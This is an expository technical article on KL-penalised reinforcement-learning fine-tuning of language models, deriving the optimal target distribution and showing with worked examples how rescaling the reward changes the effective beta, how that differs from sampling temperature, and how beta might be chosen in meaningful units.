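# How rescaling rewards changes the target distribution of an aligned language model

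## Fine-tuning with a reward and a penalty for drift

Given a prompt x, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, appends it and repeats until the output y is complete. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over all possible outputs. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of existing text. Most then train it further for some purpose, such as helpful conversation or correct answers to mathematics problems, often using reinforcement learning. In this method, the model generates outputs, a scoring function gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm raises the probability of outputs that scored well.

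The reward r(x, y) usually comes from either a model of human preferences or an automatic check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they choose. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) gives the usual training objective, which is to maximise the average of log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where y₁ is the output the annotator preferred and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This objective depends only on the difference between two scores, so a single score has no natural zero. An automatic check, such as running a program against its tests, returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) uses one objective for both cases, since they differ only in where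 the number comes from.

### Why reward alone is not enough

The simplest objective is to maximise the expected reward, E_π[r], the average score of outputs sampled from the model. If a single output has the highest reward, the best distribution gives that output probability 1 and everything else 0. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from the more familiar problems of poor exploration and a faulty reward. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly, the optimum would still be a model that always produces the same output. They also cite experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward made text less fluent and less varied.

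A full distribution is useful even in translation, where Korbak and colleagues grant there is a case for wanting only the best output. The distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty. The single most probable output is also often poor, and methods that draw on the whole distribution can improve on it.

Pass/fail rewards cause a different problem. Dymetman explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that when several outputs share the highest reward, every distribution confined to those outputs has the same expected reward. Maximizing expected reward therefore doesn't determine a single distribution. In a toy case with five possible outputs, the starting probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three outputs pass the check. A model that always produces the first output has an expected reward of 1, and so does a model that spreads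 its probability over all three.

### The penalty and its coefficient

The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, the reference model π_ref, and to charge the trained model for moving away from it. The charge is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

To estimate the divergence between the trained model and the original, one samples outputs from the trained model and averages the increase in their log probability after training. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

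KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the trained model's outputs and grows when the model produces text that was unlikely under the reference. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's outputs and grows when the trained model gives too little probability to text the reference would produce. Suppose the trained model produces only the three passing outputs of the toy case, in their original proportions. Each output's probability has doubled, so the reverse KL is log 2, about 0.69 nats. The forward KL is infinite, because the trained model gives zero probability to outputs that the reference produces half the time. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses these names, though some papers swap them.

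Standard practice uses reverse KL, which gives the objective

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of drift. At β = 0.1, an extra nat of drift improves the objective only if it raises expected reward by more than 0.1. Each prompt has its own objective of this form, and training averages over prompts.

The idea of penalizing drift came from control theory. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to networks that generate melodies and molecules, using the pretrained network as the prior and basing the reward for melodies on rules of music theory. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, and RLHF made it common. However, Dymetman notes that some work from 2025 drops the penalty as needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. The results below do not cover those runs, which have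 β = 0.

### The optimum in a few lines

For any β above zero the objective has an exact solution. Write λ = 1/β for the inverse temperature, and define the target distribution

p_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

The numerator takes each output's reference probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. These products no longer sum to one, and dividing by Z repairs that. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs. It depends on the prompt, but not on the trained model π. (Notation varies. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, put 1/β in front of the penalty, so their β corresponds to λ.)

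Now take the divergence between the trained model and this target, and substitute the definition of p_λ:

KL(π‖p_λ) = E_π[log π − log π_ref − r/β + log Z]

= KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z

= log Z − J(π)/β

Rearranging gives

J(π) = β·[log Z − KL(π‖p_λ)]

Since log Z is fixed for a given prompt, the only way to raise J is to bring π closer to p_λ. The divergence is zero exactly when the two are equal, so p_λ is the unique optimum and its score is β·log Z. Of any two models, the one with the higher J has the smaller reverse KL to p_λ, even when no setting of the network's weights reproduces p_λ exactly. Dymetman's version of the proof assumes that the reward has an upper bound and that the reference gives every output nonzero probability.

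Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) had proved the equivalence earlier, in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They remarked that Ziegler and colleagues mention the optimum without deriving it, and described β as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning".

The toy case shows the identity at work. With β = 1, Z is about 1.859 and log Z about 0.620.

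| Model | Expected reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | J(π) | KL(π‖p_λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, unchanged | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| Target p_λ | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0 |
| Passing outputs only, old proportions | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| Always the first output | 1 | 2.303 | −1.303 | 1.923 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to log Z. Both models that always pass score below the unmodified reference, because at this setting the penalty for their drift exceeds their gain in reward. The optimum still fails about 27% of the time.

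A real model has too many outputs for such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of length 100, so nobody computes Z by listing them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the classic RLHF algorithm, as one approximate optimiser for this objective. We can still examine the target, because Z cancels when we compare two outputs for the same prompt. Their odds under p_λ are their odds under π_ref multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

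The derivation contains two divergences that are easy to confuse. One is the penalty, which measures the model's divergence from the reference. The other is the model's divergence from the target, which training reduces. Textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking because, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model only needs to place mass on some high-reward region. This describes how a model that cannot match the target is likely to differ from it. The shape of the target depends instead on the reward, the reference, β and the kind of penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) adds that switching the penalty to forward KL yields a different target, and that the resulting gradient is not a forward-KL gradient.

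### The target as a posterior

The formula for p_λ has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true) and rescales the products to sum to one, giving the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret fine-tuning this way, where π_ref is the prior over outputs, exp(r/β) serves as the likelihood, and p_λ is the posterior.

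Their appendix defines an event to condition on, so that the likelihood is literal: an output is "optimal" with probability exp(r), taking β = 1. This is a valid probability only if r is never positive, but any reward with an upper bound can meet that condition if its maximum is subtracted. The subtraction doesn't change the target, because the same factor appears in the numerator and in Z. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so the target is exactly the reference model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. Few rewards have such a clear meaning, and whether a reward can be called evidence depends on what its units mean. Fan uses the more cautious term "pseudo-likelihood".

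Posteriors are usually too hard to compute exactly, and a standard alternative is variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior. It does this by raising a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. Here that log-probability is log Z, the bound is J(π)/β, and the gap between them is KL(π‖p_λ). Training with a KL penalty is therefore variational inference, with the network's weights as the search parameters.

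In the Bayesian account, the KL penalty is the contribution of the prior, whereas in the reward-maximising account it looks like a patch against collapse. Korbak and colleagues argue that the recipe works because it matches distributions, not because it pursues reward. They say that maximising reward without the divergence leads to degeneration, while methods that minimise a divergence do well even when they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable case for thinking in terms of targets, but it cannot show that the Bayesian description of a penalised run is truer than the reward-maximising one, because both describe the same objective. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account offers little guidance on hyperparameters, which include β.

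The construction is a special case of control as inference. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) attaches an optimality variable to each step an agent takes, sets the probability that the step is optimal to exp(reward), and conditions on every step being optimal. The posterior probability of a course of action is then proportional to its probability under the environment's dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. Levine uses a uniform prior over actions, whereas fine-tuning uses the reference model as the prior. Levine credits earlier versions of the idea to Todorov, Kappen, Ziebart and Toussaint, among others.

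The correspondence is exact when actions have deterministic results, as in plain text generation, where choosing a token appends it to the text. In a random environment, such as when an agent acts through unpredictable outside tools, conditioning on success produces over-optimistic, risk-seeking behaviour. Levine uses a variational version to avoid this. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) argues that Levine's framing also falls short as an account of learning to control an unknown system. The identity for J holds whether or not that criticism is right.

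### Choosing a target and reaching it

The most useful part of the Bayesian account is probably Korbak and colleagues' split of alignment into modelling (choosing the target distribution) and inference (getting a model to sample from it). Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose the target. For a rule such as "never curse", one can instead set the probability of every offending output to zero and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

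Different methods can also approach the same target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches p_λ through reverse KL. Fan shows that supervised training on the reference model's outputs, with each example weighted by exp(r/β), approaches the same p_λ through forward KL. A third option is to sample without changing the model's weights. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) do this in *Agentic Monte Carlo* for commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change. They run several copies of an agent in parallel, use a learned value function to estimate how well each run will end, and resample at chosen steps, so that weak runs tend to be dropped and strong ones copied. On three benchmark environments (online shopping, science experiments and Minecraft-style crafting), the method beat prompting. With enough computation, it also beat agents trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization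 (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The weighted runs approximate the posterior better as their number grows. Keeping only the best run, as Hwang, Suri and colleagues suggest for practical use, gives up this property for better performance.

A model can therefore disappoint either because training came close to a badly chosen target or because it missed a good one. Recent explanations of lost diversity differ on which is responsible. GX-Chen and colleagues trace the loss to the target, while Dymetman puts much of the blame on networks that cannot represent the target. A better optimiser would help if training missed a good target, but with a badly chosen target it would only bring the model closer to the wrong distribution.

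A training run's settings list β, but the target distribution also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the objective J = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) by β gives E_π[r/β] − KL(π‖π_ref), which has the same maximizing policy and contains the reward and β only as a ratio. Jaques and colleagues wrote the objective this way in 2016, with the reward divided by a constant c. Because only the ratio matters, the same β defines a different target when the reward is on another scale. This is easy to miss because the objective is now usually written with β on the penalty, which makes β appear to set the allowed drift by itself.

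## What multiplying the reward does to the target

The target depends only on the ratio of the reward to β, so multiplying the reward by a positive number c has the same effect as dividing β by c. The effective inverse temperature becomes c/β. Adding an amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves the target unchanged, because it cancels against Z(x), as the subtracted maximum did in the Bayesian reading. The new reward c·r + b(x) therefore has the same target at β as the original reward has at β/c.

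With the new reward c·r + b(x), the objective is c·(E_π[r] − (β/c)·KL(π‖π_ref)) + b(x), which ranks any two models exactly as the objective with the original reward does at β/c. Even a network that cannot represent the target therefore has the same best approximation under either setting. The training runs can still differ, because the new reward makes the gradients c times as large, and a learning rate that suits one setting may not suit the other.

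If a grader scores programs from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the target multiplies the reference model's odds of a perfect program against a worthless one by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the grader reports percentages instead and β stays the same, that factor becomes exp(1000). Raising β to 10 restores the original target.

### Changes that cancel

The result about shifts is well known from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced a way to train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. They call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards have the same optimum under the KL penalty. The rewards r and 2r are not equivalent by this definition, because their difference is r, which also depends on the output. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy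 RLHF* (2025) proves the same invariance to shifts for an objective with an entropy bonus (a reward for randomness) instead of a KL penalty.

Subtracting the mean reward for each prompt leaves the target unchanged, because it shifts the reward of every output for that prompt by the same amount. Dividing by a standard deviation rescales the reward and so changes the effective β. If the divisor varies between prompts, each prompt gets its own effective β. Adding a bonus of 0.01 per token also changes the target, because longer outputs receive a larger total bonus.

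Token-by-token rewards can also contain shifts. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) discusses potential shaping, an older technique that gives an agent hints along the way. The designer picks a function Φ of the situation so far and adds γ·Φ(next) − Φ(current) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount on later rewards. In text generation, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. If Φ is zero once the output is complete, the additions telescope to −Φ(x). This total depends only on the prompt, so the hints may change how fast a model learns but not its target.

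The formula also works backwards. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange it to

r(x, y) = β·log(p_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Someone who has both the reference model and a model that has reached its optimum can thus compute the difference in r/β between any two outputs to the same prompt, but cannot separate the reward from β.

### Why the multiplier is easy to overlook

In ordinary reinforcement learning, with no penalty, multiplying the reward by a positive factor does not change the optimal policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) explains that this multiplies every policy's expected return by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best. Engineers used to this setting may therefore treat reward scale as a numerical convenience.

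Skalse and colleagues study how much of a reward function can be recovered from a complete record of an agent's behaviour. The behaviour of a perfect maximiser leaves the reward's scale undetermined, along with much else. If the agent instead maximises reward plus entropy with a fixed weight, only two kinds of change to the reward leave its behaviour the same: potential shaping, and moving reward among random outcomes while keeping each action's average the same. Only potential shaping is relevant to text generation, which has no random outcomes after a token is chosen. Multiplying the reward is neither kind of change. When an objective has a second term that is not rescaled with the reward, the reward's scale affects behaviour and can be inferred from it.

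This issue came up in robot control before it did in language models. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots to maximise reward plus a temperature times the entropy of their actions. They then dropped the temperature from their equations because dividing the reward by it has the same effect. In their experiments, reward scale was the only hyperparameter that needed tuning. They used a scale of 5 for four simpler bodies, such as a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant", and scales of 10 and 20 for two versions of a humanoid.

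They also varied the reward scale on the ant. With small rewards, the robot acted almost at random and failed to exploit the reward. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution because it had stopped exploring. These failures have different causes. When rewards are small, a nearly random policy is optimal under the objective, so better training would not help. When rewards are large, the target policy earns more reward than the targets for smaller rewards, but the robot failed to reach it.

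A follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou et al., 2018), states that reward scale does not affect the conventional optimum, but that with an entropy term the temperature has to compensate for it. The paper's method fixes a minimum average entropy and adjusts the temperature automatically, lowering it when the policy is more random than required and raising it when the policy is less random. Doubling every reward then doubles the temperature the algorithm settles on and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A fine-tuning run that adjusts β to hold the KL divergence fixed would compensate for a multiplier in the same way, but a run with a fixed β would not.

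An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, which is the prior Levine uses. Shrinking the reward toward zero therefore moves a robot's target toward random motion and a language model's target toward the pretrained model, which is the reference in its KL penalty.

### Four answers worked in full

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2, and that β = 1. The answer with the highest reward is the least likely under the reference model.

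At a multiplier of 1, the weights π_ref·exp(r) are 0.50, 0.30 × 2.718 = 0.815, 0.15 × 2.718 = 0.408 and 0.05 × 7.389 = 0.369. They sum to Z = 2.093, and dividing them by Z gives the row just below the reference row. The other rows use exp(2r) and exp(5r) instead. Entropy is the average of −log p, in nats, and its maximum for four answers is log 4, about 1.39. The last column is the expected value of the original reward, before multiplication.

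| Multiplier | Answer 1 (r = 0) | Answer 2 (r = 1) | Answer 3 (r = 1) | Answer 4 (r = 2) | Entropy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.338 | 0.169 | 0.416 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.942 | 0.26 | 1.94 |

Optimising reward alone would give answer 4 a probability of 1 in every row. With the penalty, that probability is about 0.18, 0.42 or 0.94, depending on the row, although the settings file lists β = 1 for all of them. As the probability rises, the target also drifts further from the reference.

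The effect is easier to see in odds than in probabilities. Answer 4 starts at one tenth the probability of answer 1 and its reward is higher by 2, so multiplying the reward by c makes the odds of answer 4 against answer 1 equal to 0.1·exp(2c). These odds are 0.74, 5.5 and about 2,200 for c = 1, 2 and 5. Each unit increase in c multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so the same increase can have little effect at one scale and change which answer is more likely at another.

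Answers 2 and 3 have equal rewards, so their probabilities keep a 2:1 ratio in every row, even when they total less than 6%. A multiplier alone cannot equalize the probabilities of answers with equal rewards, which matters for diversity.

Entropy first rises and then falls. The derivative of the target's entropy with respect to λ is

dH/dλ = −Cov(r, log p_λ)

where Cov is the covariance under the target itself. Entropy grows as long as the better-rewarded answers tend to be the less probable ones, since raising them evens out the distribution. Once they have become the more probable ones, raising them further narrows it. In this example, the turn comes at c = (log 10)/2, about 1.15, where answers 1 and 4 are equally likely. At c = log 10, about 2.30, they have exactly exchanged their original probabilities, and the entropy is back at its starting value of 1.14 nats. Only beyond that point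 is the target narrower than the reference.

The shape of this curve depends on the reference. If the reference had already favoured the high-reward answers, the covariance would have been positive from the start and every increase in scale would have narrowed the distribution. The entropy of a model's outputs is a poor gauge of its effective inverse temperature because two different reward scales can give the same entropy. Here, the entropy is 1.14 nats both with no reward training and with the reward multiplied by 2.3.

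### Tilting the prior and tempering it

Since λ is an inverse temperature, it is tempting to compare a larger reward with a lower sampling temperature, the setting T that many interfaces expose to users. Sampling at T raises probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. Applied to whole outputs from the target, this gives

p_λ(y|x)^(1/T) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1/T)·exp(r(x, y)/(βT))

Multiplying the reward by 1/T would produce the second factor but not the first. The first appears because a low sampling temperature also sharpens the reference model's distribution, including differences in probability unrelated to the reward.

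In the four-answer case, the two operations pull the best answer in opposite directions:

| Distribution | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 1 | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 | 0.94 |
| Multiplier 2 | 0.076 | 0.338 | 0.169 | 0.416 | 1.34 |
| Multiplier 1, sampled at T = 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.546 | 0.137 | 0.112 | 0.91 |
| Multiplier 2, sampled at T = 2 | 0.144 | 0.304 | 0.215 | 0.337 | 1.19 |

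Doubling the reward raises the probability of answer 4 from 0.18 to 0.42. Halving the sampling temperature instead lowers it to 0.11 and slightly reduces the expected reward, because this also squares the reference model's low probability for answer 4. The ratio of answer 2's probability to answer 3's rises from 2:1 to 4:1 when the temperature is halved. As the temperature T approaches zero, sampling from the original target always gives answer 2, its most probable answer, whereas increasing the reward multiplier without limit concentrates the target on answer 4.

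The last row shows that sampling at a higher temperature does not fully repair an overlarge reward. The higher temperature restores the tilt to its value at multiplier 1, but it also makes the prior flatter than the reference, so answer 4 has almost twice the probability it should have. Answer 4 happens to be good, but in a real model a flatter prior also makes misspellings and broken sentences more likely, which are rightly rare under the reference.

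Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, put both operations into one family, which they call "tempered and tilted". With a for the power on the prior, it is

p(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^a·exp(λ·r(x, y))

(The paper writes α for a and β for λ.) The standard target has a = 1. Multiplying the reward by c changes λ to cλ and leaves a at 1. Sampling whole outputs at temperature T divides both a and λ by T. At a = 0, the prior drops out and only the reward affects an output's probability. As a grows with λ fixed, the distribution concentrates on the reference model's single most likely output, and as λ grows with a fixed, it concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward.

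Wang and colleagues also show that changing the reward can produce any member of the family. Adding k·log π_ref(y|x) to r, with β unchanged, gives a target with a = 1 + k/β, because exp(k·log π_ref/β) is another power of the prior. A team that wants its model to favour text that is likely under the reference model, perhaps for fluency, might add such a term without thinking of it as a temperature. If it later multiplies the combined reward by c, a becomes 1 + ck/β and λ becomes c/β, so the rescaling both tilts and tempers. To imitate sampling at T exactly, one would multiply the reward by 1/T and add β·(1/T − 1)·log π_ref.

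One of their experiments shows how the best a and λ depend on the reward's accuracy. The researchers paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that answers questions about images, with an artificial reward that picked the right option at a rate they controlled. On a multiple-choice science test, ordinary sampling from the reference was right 63.4% of the time. Always taking its most likely option, the limit of pure tempering, gave 66.1%. They then chose a and λ on 200 questions and tested on the other 4,041. With a highly accurate reward, the best a was close to zero, since following the reward was enough. With a moderately accurate one, the best a was larger, and the method relied more on the reference's confidence. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, the best λ was negative, because a reward that bad is evidence against the options it favours.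 In that range, with a held at 1 and negative λ ruled out, the best choice was to ignore the reward. The setting is simple, with at most five single-letter answers, but it allowed exact sampling from the family, so the results do not depend on how well an optimiser worked.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reaches the same family of targets by changing the KL penalty. One part of this penalty rewards high entropy in the trained model, and the other rewards outputs that are likely under the reference model. Normally β multiplies both parts. If the entropy part has its own coefficient η, the target becomes π_ref^(β/η)·exp(r/η). Raising η above β is equivalent to sampling whole outputs from the standard target at a temperature of η/β. This weakens the influence of both the reference model and the reward, whereas raising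 β in the standard objective weakens only that of the reward.

### Sampling temperature works token by token

The formula for sampling at T assumed that temperature acts on whole outputs. The usual setting acts on each token in turn. For a one-token answer there is no difference, but for longer outputs the distributions generally disagree, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. Token-level sampling raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and divides by a normaliser for that step. The probability of a whole output is then

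π(y|x)^(1/T) / (Z₁·Z₂·…·Z_n)

where each normaliser Z_t depends on the tokens before it. Tempering whole outputs divides by one constant shared by all of them. The two agree only if the product of the step normalisers is the same for every output.

Tempering whole outputs can give a very different distribution from token-level sampling at the same temperature. In a two-step example, the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. Only one continuation can follow A, but three equally likely ones can follow B, so each complete output that starts with B has probability 0.2. Tempering whole outputs at T = 0.5 squares their probabilities, which gives weights of 0.16 for the output that starts with A and 0.04 for each of the other three, so A's share is 57%. Token-level sampling squares the first-token probabilities instead, which gives weights of 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B,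 so A's share is 31%. According to Karan and Du, tempering whole outputs generally favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations, while token-level sampling favours tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) distinguishes a local change at each token from a global reweighting of outputs. Global reweighting takes more computation. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly regenerating parts of an output and accepting or rejecting each revision, so one answer takes many rounds of generation.

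Slocum and colleagues compare the two kinds of tempering on two-sentence stories about a doctor. At a token-level temperature of 1.4, a model trained by direct preference optimisation produced more varied stories, but some broke down into fragments of code and invented words. A model trained with their split penalty, at a whole-output temperature of 2, gained a similar amount of variety with much less damage. The two models also have different weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sampling rule. The results still fit the theory, in which tempering whole outputs preserves their order from most to least likely, while token-level tempering may change it.

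### When "retuning the temperature" misleads

The word "temperature" is accurate if it refers to the reward term of the formula, which is how Korbak and colleagues use it when they describe exp(r/β) as evidence "scaled by temperature β". In Bayesian terms, multiplying the reward by c raises the likelihood to the power c and leaves the prior unchanged. Doubling the reward therefore has the same effect as counting the same evidence twice. Two full rounds of training would also have this effect if both used the same reward and β, each reached its optimum, and the second used the first round's result as its reference.

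Multiplying the reward can be mistaken for changing the model's temperature. Rescaling the reward is equivalent to tempering the target distribution only if log π_ref is a straight-line function of the reward across the outputs to a prompt. Two outputs with equal rewards but different reference probabilities are enough to rule this out, and any pass/fail check produces many such pairs.

The condition does hold in a few cases. A uniform reference satisfies it because log π_ref is then constant. Soft actor-critic has this setting, so calling its reward scale an inverse temperature causes no confusion. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) works out another case, in which the reference is proportional to exp(r). The target is then a sharpened copy of the reference, proportional to π_ref^(1 + 1/β), and the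 exponent is 11 when β = 0.1.

Jiao and colleagues also analyse training on a model's own confidence, with no outside judge. They use a variant of self-certainty, which is high when the model's next-token distributions are far from uniform. Because this reward changes with the model, the formula for a fixed reward does not apply. For outputs of length L, the optimum is π_ref^(Lβ/(Lβ − 1)), provided Lβ is greater than 1. Multiplying the reward by c changes the exponent to Lβ/(Lβ − c), which is equivalent to sampling whole outputs from the reference at temperature 1 − c/(Lβ). With 1,000-token outputs and β = 0.005, that temperature is 0.8 at c = 1, 0.6 at c = 2 and zero at c = 5. With this reward, a larger multiplier lowers the temperature of the whole output distribution, because the reward contains no information beyond the model's own probabilities.

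## Choosing a scale in known units

A value of β means little unless one knows what a unit of reward is worth. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, reports human ratings of models trained with several values of β. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. A sweep like this can find a good setting, but it requires one training run per value, and the result applies only to rewards on the same scale. To use a setting in another project, one has to tie it to something measurable outside the reward model.

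### What Bayes' rule leaves open

When the target distribution is read as a Bayesian posterior, a reward that is a log-likelihood has a fixed scale, because ordinary Bayesian inference uses the likelihood once and does not tune its weight. In Korbak and colleagues' example of inoffensive text, λ = 1 corresponds to one judgement that a text is inoffensive. Setting λ = 2 amounts to requiring two independent judgements, which is stricter.

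Few rewards are log-probabilities. Subtracting the maximum makes any bounded reward look like one, but this works for every λ, and a larger λ just defines a rarer event. Every value of β therefore has an equally good Bayesian description, which explains why there is limited guidance on choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues conceded.

Statisticians had already met this problem. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, wanted to update beliefs about a quantity such as a median without modelling the whole process behind the data. They replaced the log-likelihood with a loss l(θ, x), which measures how badly a value θ fits the data x, and arrived at

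posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ)·exp(−w·l(θ, x))

This has the same form as the fine-tuning target, with θ corresponding to outputs, the negative loss to the reward, and w to λ. The argument for the formula starts from coherence, which requires that updating on two pieces of data together give the same result as updating on one and then the other. Coherence leads to a KL penalty for leaving the prior, but it holds for every positive w. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, w is 1, but for any other loss someone has to choose w. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) warns that too large a weight makes the posterior too concentrated and exaggerates what the data show.

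Most of the remedies in this literature don't carry over to language models. Bissiri and colleagues suggest choosing w so that posterior intervals match classical confidence intervals. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains another rule, from Holmes and Walker, which matches the expected information gain to that of an ordinary Bayesian update. Both rules assume that data keep arriving from some process and that θ has a correct value to learn. In fine-tuning, the reward function is already given in full, and no single output is the true one.

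One suggestion does transfer. Bissiri and colleagues point out that w follows at once if the analyst can say how far the odds between any two values should move. For a language model, take two outputs whose rewards differ by Δr, decide on the factor F by which training should multiply their odds, and set

β = Δr / log F

If a good answer scores 2.5 higher than a mediocre one and the odds between them should shift by a factor of F = 20, β is 2.5/ln 20, or about 0.83. This calculation takes a minute and needs no training run. But F is a judgement about one pair of answers, and another pair may suggest a different β.

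McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that a posterior of this form is an ordinary Bayesian one only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise they call it a "decision posterior", a randomised rule chosen by trading expected loss against distance from a default, and its scale is part of the decision. They add that the normalising constant then no longer measures evidence, because adding a constant to the loss changes the normalising constant but not the posterior. The same is true of Z in fine-tuning, so a higher log Z doesn't make one reward function better supported than another.

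This objection seems right for most rewards used in training. It doesn't change the mathematics of the target, since p_λ is the optimum whatever we call it. But it means we can't presume that β = 1 is correct just because Bayes' rule has no exponent. We have to justify a particular β by what the resulting model will do.

### Log-odds of human preference

A reward model trained on human comparisons comes closest to having a natural unit. The usual training objective assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that a person prefers one output to the other. If people choose y₁ over y₂ three times out of four, the odds are 3:1 and the reward difference is log 3, about 1.10.

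At β = 1, the target multiplies the reference model's odds between the two outputs by 3. At β = 0.5 the factor is 3² = 9, and at β = 0.1 it is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The factor is the human odds raised to the power 1/β, so a small β turns a moderate preference into near-certainty. If InstructGPT's reward model was calibrated, β = 0.02, which was among its best settings, would turn a 3:1 preference into a factor of 3⁵⁰, about 7 × 10²³. People may have liked the resulting models partly because training stopped far short of that target.

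Setting β = 1 passes on human preferences without amplifying them, but it isn't equivalent to conditioning on human approval. Suppose y₂ ties with some fixed baseline answer, while people prefer y₁ to the baseline 3:1. Conditioning on a win against the baseline multiplies the odds of y₁ over y₂ by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, whereas setting β = 1 multiplies them by 3. To get a factor of 3 by conditioning, we would have to draw an output from the reference model, have a person independently choose from the same set of outputs with probabilities proportional to exp(r), and keep only the cases where the two match. There is no particular reason to condition on such a match, so β = 1 is best seen as a convenient convention.

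Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even this convention distorts human preferences. On questions of taste, they want the model to give each answer as often as people favour it, so that a 70:30 preference for apples over oranges produces apples 70% of the time. At β = 1, the standard target multiplies the human odds by the reference model's odds, so it matches human preferences only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. If people prefer tea to coffee 3:1 but the reference model favours coffee 99:1, the target still favours coffee 33:1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority answer almost disappears, preference collapse. A perfect reward model doesn't prevent it, and neither does replacing KL with a related divergence.

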